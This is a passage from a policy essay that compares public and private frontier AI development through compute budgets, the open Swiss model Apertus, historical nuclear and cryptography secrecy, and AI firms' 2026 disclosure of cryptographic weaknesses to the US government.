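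The EU and participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to "AI factories", supercomputing centres that researchers and companies can use, and to smaller sites that connect to them, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. The announced investment is €30 billion, including up to €10 billion of public money, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That just covers the first-phase grants listed in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (2026), and most of the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

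If all seven were built as planned, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total, most of them probably more powerful than an H100. Together they might match the computing power one leading developer had in 2025, but the seven would not open until 2028 or 2029 and would serve a whole continent.

The table shows how long Anthropic took in the first half of 2026 to spend an amount on computing equal to each programme's public money, using rough exchange rates.

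| Programme | Public money | What it mainly pays for | Anthropic's computing bill for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Coordination, a website and training | 17 hours |
| New British Sovereign AI money | £120 million | Stakes in companies and research contracts | 3 days |
| EU AI factories | €2.6 billion | Supercomputers and help for their users | 2 months |
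| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | Scientific research, data and computing | Over 3 months |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | Part of the cost of mostly private sites | About 8 months |

Governments have justified most of this spending as a way to advance science, grow the economy and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Oversight is at best a by-product. NAIRR comes closest to treating oversight as a purpose, since its official goals include research on how models work and how far people can trust them.

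Checking models takes far less computing than building them, so the small scale matters less for oversight. A government that mainly wanted oversight could also get it more cheaply than by developing models. IFP's "equipped" version of the US centre would cost $84 million a year, less than 2% of what agencies have committed to Genesis.

### What an open public model reveals

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the country's national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes the model's training data, code, weights and methods as documented and reproducible. Training data is among the things leading companies disclose least. Outsiders can check whether a test question was in Apertus's training data. Researchers can also remove some of the data, retrain a small version of the model and see what changes,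 which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude.

Users have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but weaknesses on important tasks still limit its competitiveness, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The largest version has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

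6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one-sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, is already training on thousands of chips in Lugano. Schlag says it will be the largest model the project can train on its own infrastructure.

The Swiss can publish everything partly because Apertus is not very dangerous. If Apertus 2.0 could take over a hardened company network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, publishing its weights would give criminals the same ability. A responsible public laboratory would have to keep such a model closed, for the same reason OpenAI does. It would still have no competitors to hide its data from and less reason to conceal a bad test score, so it could probably publish more than a company with an equally capable model. But Apertus is only weak evidence of how open a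 public laboratory at the frontier would be.

### Secrecy in public hands

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, legally belonged to the American public. It cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, but most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. He dropped the matter when Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president.

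The war justified much of this secrecy, and the government relaxed some of it afterwards. The army published a technical history within days of the bombings, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a congressional committee to oversee it. But officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the project injected 18 people with plutonium. In a 1947 memo, the commission told staff to classify documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Few Americans knew the details until a newspaper identified some of the victims in 1993.

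Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, is a closer parallel to AI because companies and universities work on it too. In the 1970s the US government adopted an IBM cipher as the standard for civilian use, after the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed it. The final version had a shorter key than IBM first planned and some unexplained design features, which led many academics to suspect a deliberate weakness. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated in private and reported in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key, but had certified the design as free of any weakness it knew of.

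The committee seems to have been right about the design. Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack, and the standard resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known of the method 20 years earlier, strengthened the cipher against it, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA.

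In a later case, NIST, now the US centre's parent agency, approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007, a year after the approval, that whoever had chosen the generator's constants might be able to predict its output and so break the encryption that relied on it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planted this weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Outsiders could not reliably tell the earlier secret improvement from this suspected sabotage until independent researchers worked out the mathematics.

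### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and they told the US government. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to move immediately to newer "post-quantum" standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. An American official would not say which companies had made the discoveries, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

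Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement identifying themselves as the companies. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

By then The New York Times had reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency asked them to leave such work to small teams that coordinate closely with it. The joint statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) takes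 this as a sign that the companies are still running tests.

The companies have a strong reason to withhold the methods, because publishing them could help an attacker before other organisations have changed their systems. Withholding the dates is harder to justify, because they would probably help an attacker much less and would let outsiders judge how quickly the companies and the government acted.

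Earlier that week, Anthropic had been more open about a different result, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that Anthropic showed the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, then published it. Anthropic said this result had no practical consequences for today's systems. The same private company published one finding and withheld another, so the danger of the finding seems to have mattered more than who owned the laboratory.

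The table shows who could examine the main decisions.

| Decision | Legislators | Courts | Cleared experts | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies told the government first | Committees can question both sides | Have no obvious case to hear | Can check what the companies reported | Knows that it happened, but not when |
| The companies withheld the methods | Can seek a secret briefing or subpoena records | Could order disclosure only within a lawsuit | Can check the mathematics if the companies share it | Has to trust the companies and officials |
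| The NSA asked for a pause | Intelligence committees can question the agency | Have little to review unless the request becomes an order | Can judge whether the research is too dangerous | Learned of it from the press |

Cleared experts have the best view of all three. Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. His confirmation is useful corroboration from a second government, but independent cryptographers cannot repeat the check. Some companies also know more than the public. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on "a big deal" and could not yet give the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

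A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order, because if a company quietly agrees to it, there is nobody to bring a case. If the NSA had banned the research or its publication, the companies could have argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech. A mathematician made that argument with some success against export rules on encryption software in the 1990s.

If a state laboratory had found the weaknesses, it might have had more reason to stay silent, because an intelligence agency could use them to read other countries' messages. The NSA's public warning is evidence that the agency does not always stay silent. But two companies already knew of the weaknesses, and a flaw is less useful to a spy agency when others have found it.

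### Elections and classification

Supporters of public development argue that voters can remove the people in charge, which they cannot do at a company. Congress also controls the money. Both chambers have rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Only shareholders and lenders have comparable control over Anthropic's spending. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for its records and sue if it refuses, a right nobody has against a private company.

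These advantages are real for unclassified civilian research but much weaker for secret work, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records and members of Congress outside a few committees may not learn enough to object. Genesis already includes both kinds of work. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, some of its projects are meant to speed up the design and testing of nuclear weapons components. The public will see little of those projects.

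Critics can also point to a recent case in which a court reviewed a secret programme but the public could not read its ruling. In March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court objected to search tools that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, but approved another year of surveillance. The government missed its own 13 September deadline for releasing the ruling. In late October two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff, were still demanding its publication, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, a summary of a WIRED report. The law behind the programme lapsed in June because Congress did not renew it, but collection continues under the court's approval.

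Ordinary courts often defer to claims of secrecy. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the air force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash. The court did not read the report before ruling. The report, declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little of military importance.

Employees of a state project would take greater risks in speaking out. An Anthropic researcher who resigns to warn the public may lose money, but an official who reveals classified information can go to prison. Companies also help expose one another's problems. OpenAI's disclosure of its breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records, whereas a single national laboratory would have no domestic rival to prompt such a search. A national laboratory would also put the most capable AI in the hands of a government that already controls the army and the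 police.

Supporters can reply that company secrecy is a poor safeguard too, since managers may hide a danger for profit and the public cannot vote them out. They are right that a government laboratory would tell elected leaders more than a company does now. But the most capable models are also the most useful for hacking and weapons research, so a government would probably classify much of the work, and the public would then know less about frontier AI than it does now.

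### What would make public development answerable

A public laboratory should not examine itself. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics accused it of neglecting safety in favour of promotion. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A state AI laboratory would need a similar separation. Its examiner would also need the right to publish, which the US centre lost in practice in June 2026.

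The rules on publication would have to specify who decides what stays secret and what happens when officials miss a deadline. The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, a bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, is a partial model. It would require the NSA to write two reports on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, each with a public version, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*. The surveillance ruling suggests that such a duty needs an outside enforcer, such as a judge who can release a document if the agency misses the deadline.

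Legislators would need regular access that did not depend on the goodwill of the president or the majority party. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat as saying that in November 2026 its Republican chairman kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive about chips that reached China. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* notes that Trump has also told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them about their government work. A law could give members of both parties, and technical staff with clearances, a standing right to see test results and incident reports. It could also protect employees who take a concern directly to those members or staff.

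An international laboratory could copy CERN's ban on military work and its duty to publish, but member states would have to agree on what to do if a civilian model turned out to be good at breaking into computers. They might publish the methods and test results but not the weights, and let inspectors from every member state see whatever was unpublished. Funding would also be an obstacle. CERN's members pay it a little over 1 billion Swiss francs a year, roughly an eighth of what Anthropic spends on computing for training, research and internal use.
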